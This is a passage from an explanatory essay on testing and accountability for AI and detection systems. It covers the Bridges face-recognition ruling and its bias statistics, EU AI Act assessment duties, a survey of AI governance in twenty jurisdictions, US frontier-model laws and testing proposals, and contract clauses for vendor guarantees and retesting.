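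The force pointed to a statement from an employee of NEC, which made the software. He said the training data contained roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities, but that its exact make-up was commercially sensitive. The force obtained this statement only after Bridges had sued. The judges accepted that NEC might have understandable reasons for secrecy, but said this did not discharge the force's own duty.

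Anil Jain, a computer scientist who gave evidence for Bridges, argued that nobody could rule out bias without knowing who was in the training data. That seems too strong, because although training data can help to explain a bias, testers can measure one without it by sending volunteers of known race and sex past the cameras, as the National Physical Laboratory later did. NEC's secrecy about the data therefore didn't prevent the force from testing the software.

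The force also had its own figures. A police constable reviewed about a year of deployments, in which the software raised 290 alerts:

| Person who set off the alert | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 64 | 124 | 188 |
| Women | 18 | 84 | 102 |
| Total | 82 | 208 | 290 |

He classed 98% of the people in the correct alerts and 98.5% of those in the wrong ones as "white north European", and concluded that he had seen no bias.

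The court found these figures insufficient because nobody knew the race or sex of the people who had passed without setting off an alert. In the constable's figures, about 205 of the 208 wrong alerts involved white people and 3 involved others, but the error rate for each group depends on how many of its members passed the cameras. Suppose 100,000 people passed in total. If 1,500 of them were not white, the software wrongly flagged both groups at about the same rate, roughly 1 in 500. If only 300 were not white, it wrongly flagged them nearly five times as often as white people, and if 6,000 were not white, about a quarter as often.

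The missing information was hard to get because the system protected people's privacy by deleting their data almost immediately if they set off no alert. The judges accepted this, but said the software might still have a built-in bias "which needs to be tested".

About 82% of alerts for women were wrong, compared with 66% for men, which should have prompted more questions than it did. The constable explained that a number of the women's false alerts came from two people with such generic features that the software often matched them to others. That may be true, but police would still be stopping women because of those false alerts. However, the gap doesn't prove bias, since the share of alerts that are wrong also depends on how many wanted men and women walk past.

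The lower court had been reassured because an officer checked every match before anyone acted on it. The appeal judges replied that people also make mistakes, especially when identifying strangers, and that a force can't learn from such checks whether its software is biased. The force was only running a trial, but this didn't help its case. The judges thought it could be even more important to gather the relevant information before or during a trial.

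### What Bridges leaves open

The court had no evidence that this software was biased and did not find that it was. The duty concerns how a public body reaches a decision, and it requires only reasonable steps. A force could test its software properly, find a small difference between groups, and still meet the duty if it considered the difference seriously before going ahead. Other discrimination laws might still prevent it from using the software.

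The ruling also doesn't specify how many volunteers a force should test, or whether it should use its own staff or an outside laboratory. Private companies, such as supermarkets, don't normally owe this duty, even if they run the same software. The government's surveillance camera code at the time said that face recognition should be "suitably validated", but breaking the code did not in itself make anyone liable.

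Bridges is still a useful warning for buyers outside Britain about relying on the seller. If the law makes an operator responsible for a decision and the seller refuses to share information, the operator may be unable to defend the decision.

### The European Union's division of work

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 gives most of the checking to the developer (the "provider" in the Act) rather than the operator (the "deployer"). Before selling a "high-risk" system, the provider must show that the system meets requirements for accuracy, data quality and human oversight, among others. The current rules are in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act in which the law firm Osborne Clarke has marked this year's amendments.

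For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, the provider assesses itself. Biometric systems are the main exception. A company that sells software for picking faces out of a crowd may assess itself only if it has followed official European standards or specifications that cover all the requirements. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an outside organisation that a government has approved to assess products. The rules work out roughly as follows for the systems that airports, schools and police buy:

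| System | Who assesses it before sale under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Face recognition for a stadium | The provider, if it followed the standards in full; otherwise a notified body that it chooses |
| The same software for a police force | The provider, on the same condition; otherwise a public supervisory authority |
| A lie detector for police interviews | The provider |
| An airport baggage scanner | Separate aviation security rules apply |
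| A school weapon scanner, gunshot detector or network intrusion detector | Probably nobody, because no high-risk category seems to fit |

The last row covers many of the products whose test results buyers have most trouble checking. The first row also repeats a weakness of the old system in Gujarat, since a provider that needs a notified body can look for a lenient one. For police customers, the Act removes that choice. (It also bans police from using live face recognition in public except for a few listed purposes.)

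Deployers of high-risk systems have lighter duties. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, and keep its logs for at least six months. If they see a serious risk, they must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using the system. A deployer that did all this would probably notice a large number of false alarms but could easily overlook missed threats, because the Act doesn't require deployers to plant test cases.

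The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, deals with one of the difficulties in Bridges. It lets providers and deployers use sensitive data, such as people's race, to look for bias. They may do so only if other data would not be enough, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. The provision doesn't require deployers to look for bias, so a police force could still choose not to.

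A deployer also becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, changes the system substantially, or repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use. For example, a shopping centre that buys software to count visitors and adapts it to recognise known shoplifters would have to arrange the assessment itself. Under the 2026 amendment, the original developer would have to supply technical documents, warn of known limitations and ways the system fails, and give enough access for testing. The developer can avoid these duties by stating clearly from the start that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one, and careful developers will probably include this statement in every contract.

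### Later deadlines and the Commission's own tests

The high-risk rules are not yet in force. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, including biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. The general date had been 2 August 2026. A stadium that buys face recognition today therefore can't assume that anyone has assessed the system under the Act.

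Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model itself if the developer's documents don't show whether the model complies, or to investigate Europe-wide risks. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. A developer that breaks the rules or refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Evaluators embedded at OpenAI or Anthropic have no comparable power because they need the company's permission.

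The Commission doesn't have to test every model. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to test their own, including by attacking them, but it doesn't require developers to hire outside testers.

The July amendment makes the Commission's AI Office responsible, with some exceptions, for any required outside assessment of a high-risk product that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Commission assigns the work to a notified body, which acts on its behalf, and can withdraw the assignment if the body does it badly. The company pays the notified body directly but doesn't choose it, which removes the main incentive for leniency without requiring a central fund.

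### A survey of twenty jurisdictions

Most governments ask for less than the European Union does. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers jurisdictions with no frontier developer of their own, including Britain, Japan, Brazil, Kenya and the European Union, which it counts as one. It leaves out the United States and China. Sixteen of the twenty have provisions on evaluating or verifying general-purpose AI, 136 in total. Ninety of these provide for self-assessment and 30 for assessment by an independent third party. Some allow either and are counted in both groups.

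These figures count provisions, and each relevant section of a document generally counts as one, whether the document is a law, a guideline, a strategy or a bill that may never pass. A government that splits its guidance into many short sections therefore adds more to the total than one that writes a single strict rule. New South Wales alone accounts for 13 of Australia's 25 provisions. The 90 provisions do not show that developers carry out two-thirds of all tests, or that two-thirds of governments prefer self-assessment.

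Only six of the 136 provisions are in binding law, and only two of those require developers to evaluate their models, one in the European Union and one in South Korea. Another 23 set up institutes, toolkits and the like without requiring anyone to run a test. Most provisions that call for a test don't specify what counts as passing.

Public testers also tend to lack authority. Of the eleven jurisdictions with an evaluation body, only the European Union has one that can act on what it finds. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested many frontier models, but companies choose which ones to submit, and the institute can't make them change anything.

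The survey leaves out defence, national security and court rulings, so it doesn't cover Bridges. It also can't show how people respond to the rules. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey", which suggests that non-binding rules may have more effect in Japan than elsewhere. Even so, the survey makes it hard to argue that independent testing of general-purpose AI is already a normal legal requirement.

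### What American states require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in 2025, requires large developers of frontier models to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. New York has a similar law, the RAISE Act. According to Lawfare, the threshold for both laws is $500 million in annual revenue.

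Neither law requires a developer to hire an outside tester. California's requires the developer to say how far outside evaluators were involved, but a developer that used none can comply by saying so. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* presents regular independent evaluation as a step beyond what both states require. Illinois will begin requiring such evaluation in 2028, although developers will commission their own audits.

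California may follow, since by October 2026 it had also passed laws on AI auditors and, according to a CalMatters story carried by News From The States, wanted to make audits mandatory. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that how California carries out SB 53 will influence AI policy well beyond the state. This is likely because many of the largest developers are headquartered in California.

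These laws cover frontier models, so they do not help a school district choosing a weapon scanner. The district can rely on general advertising law and on whatever terms it negotiates for itself. The FTC used advertising law against Evolv after schools had already bought its scanners.

### Proposals for compulsory outside testing

Some of the pressure for stricter federal law comes from Anthropic, itself a developer. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for mandatory third-party testing. Anthropic's accompanying proposal would have each frontier developer engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, who would publish a review of the developer's tests and risk reports. Under that wording, the evaluator would not have to run new tests.

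Amodei's outline of November 2026 goes further, with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to slow the most advanced development. The government could block risky training, and developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei says Anthropic has taken first steps towards following the plan voluntarily. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that the company is running a 14-day version of the speed limit.

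Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the plan was poorly received outside Anthropic. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture". He meant that a leading company was trying to shape the rules in its own favour. Parekh notes that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, which may give the proposals a better chance, though the president could still veto them.

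The suspicion of regulatory capture is reasonable, because Anthropic would gain from rules that hurt its rivals more than itself. A revenue threshold like the one in California and New York spares small companies the direct cost. Lawfare reports that start-ups dispute how much this helps them, and they may be right, because a bank that gets an audit report from a large AI company could start demanding one from every supplier, including those the law exempts.

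The objection also applies to some parts of the plan more than others. Embedded evaluators can embarrass Anthropic as easily as OpenAI, and a waiting period would first delay whichever company had the strongest model. The greater risk is probably that the largest developers will help write the tests, which may then suit their methods and be needlessly awkward for a company that works differently. Congress could reduce that risk by having a public body write the tests and by publishing the developers' comments on the drafts. Dropping outside testing altogether would leave the same large companies to check their own systems.

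Another proposal would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, to evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI could not stop a release, however, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the rule's effectiveness would then be limited by CAISI's capacity. Suppose five developers each release four models a year, and CAISI has one team that needs six weeks per model. The team could evaluate eight of the twenty models each year, and the other twelve could be released without an evaluation.

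The Institute for Security and Technology adds that, with only about five frontier developers, a government-run service might be quicker and more independent than a new market of private assessors. That makes sense for now, since private assessors would also need years to build up skilled staff. CAISI would still need enough people, and probably the power to extend its deadline when a developer delays access.

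International commitments are even weaker. On 9 November 2026 six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web, the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and set no deadlines or common limits on risk. A company could decide that outside testing was never appropriate and still say it had kept its promise. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

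### Performance guarantees and penalties

If no law assigns the duty to test a system, the contract between developer and operator determines who has to test it and who pays for a bad result. A contract can also shift the cost when the law does assign that duty. South Wales Police could have had NEC agree to pay its legal bills, but the force would still have been the party that broke the law.

Holden and colleagues advise airports to ask vendors what accuracy they promise and what penalty they will pay if the system falls short. They also recommend setting measurable targets, such as detection accuracy and false alarm rates, and checking them in a pilot. This is good advice, but a promise of "accuracy" alone is not enough. The contract should specify a guaranteed detection rate and false alarm rate at the same threshold, and which test weapons count. It has to state the threshold because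 the buyer can often change it. Face recognition manufacturers, for example, usually suggest a threshold, but most systems let the user choose another. A vendor can fairly refuse to guarantee results at a setting it didn't recommend.

Penalties are harder to write than guarantees because test results vary by chance. Suppose a vendor promises that its scanner will sound an alarm for 90% of test weapons, and the school runs 60 trials. A scanner that detects exactly 90% will miss six on average, but it will often miss seven or eight. If the penalty starts at 11 misses, the vendor of that scanner has only about a 3% chance of paying. A scanner that detects only 80% would trigger the penalty about two times in three. The vendor and the school should agree on the number of trials before either has seen a result.

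The contract should also separate the scanner's mistakes from the guards'. If the scanner sounds an alarm for 56 of the 60 weapons and the guards find 45 of those 56, the vendor is responsible for 4 misses and the school for 11. Without a record of both the alarms and the guards' searches, each side can blame the other for all 15 missed weapons.

A penalty has to be large enough to matter to the vendor. The Granite School District's lease works out at $70,000 a year, so a 5% refund would be $3,500, which few vendors would worry about. A right to return the equipment and get the remaining money back would be worth far more. Utica kept scanners it no longer trusted because it couldn't afford to remove them, and a clause like that might have allowed it to return them. Vendors will resist or ask for a higher price, but a company that believes its own detection rate should expect to pay out rarely.

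### Access, publication and retesting

An operator can also use a contract to get information that the law doesn't require the vendor to disclose. A police force buying face recognition could require the vendor to supply error rates by race and sex, and to let a laboratory of the force's choice test each version. The vendor could still keep its training data secret. If it refused even these terms, the force would know before buying that it might struggle to meet its duty.

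Under the AI Act, a company that sells a high-risk system must have a written agreement with the suppliers of its AI models and components that sets out the information and technical access the company needs to comply. The July amendment exempts free, open-source tools, but not general-purpose models. A stadium could similarly require its installer to pass on any test results the software's developer provides.

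A right to publish needs limits that both sides can accept. The vendor might agree that a school can share detection and false alarm rates with other districts but keep the list of undetected weapons confidential. Public bodies should avoid promising complete secrecy, because freedom of information laws may override it. The fuller report on Evolv's stadium test became public through such a law.

Updates can make earlier test results out of date. NEC's witness in Bridges said the company typically released a new version of its algorithm once a year. Because the equality duty is continuing, a force that tested the software once in 2017 could not have relied on the result for long. The Japanese government's 2026 guideline on generative AI, which Schwab and colleagues describe, requires suppliers to verify a system before release and again after a major update to the model. It binds only companies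 that sell to the government, but buyers anywhere can write the same requirement into their contracts.

"Major" is hard to define. A vendor may call a new detection model a minor improvement, but a buyer that demands a full retest after every bug fix will end up with old software. A more practical contract would require a short, fixed set of trials after any change to the detection software, and the full set if the results get noticeably worse or the vendor has retrained the system. The operator should be able to keep the old version until the new one passes, unless the update fixes a security hole. The contract can make the vendor pay for retests that its updates make necessary, and the school pay for those needed because it moved the scanner to a different entrance.
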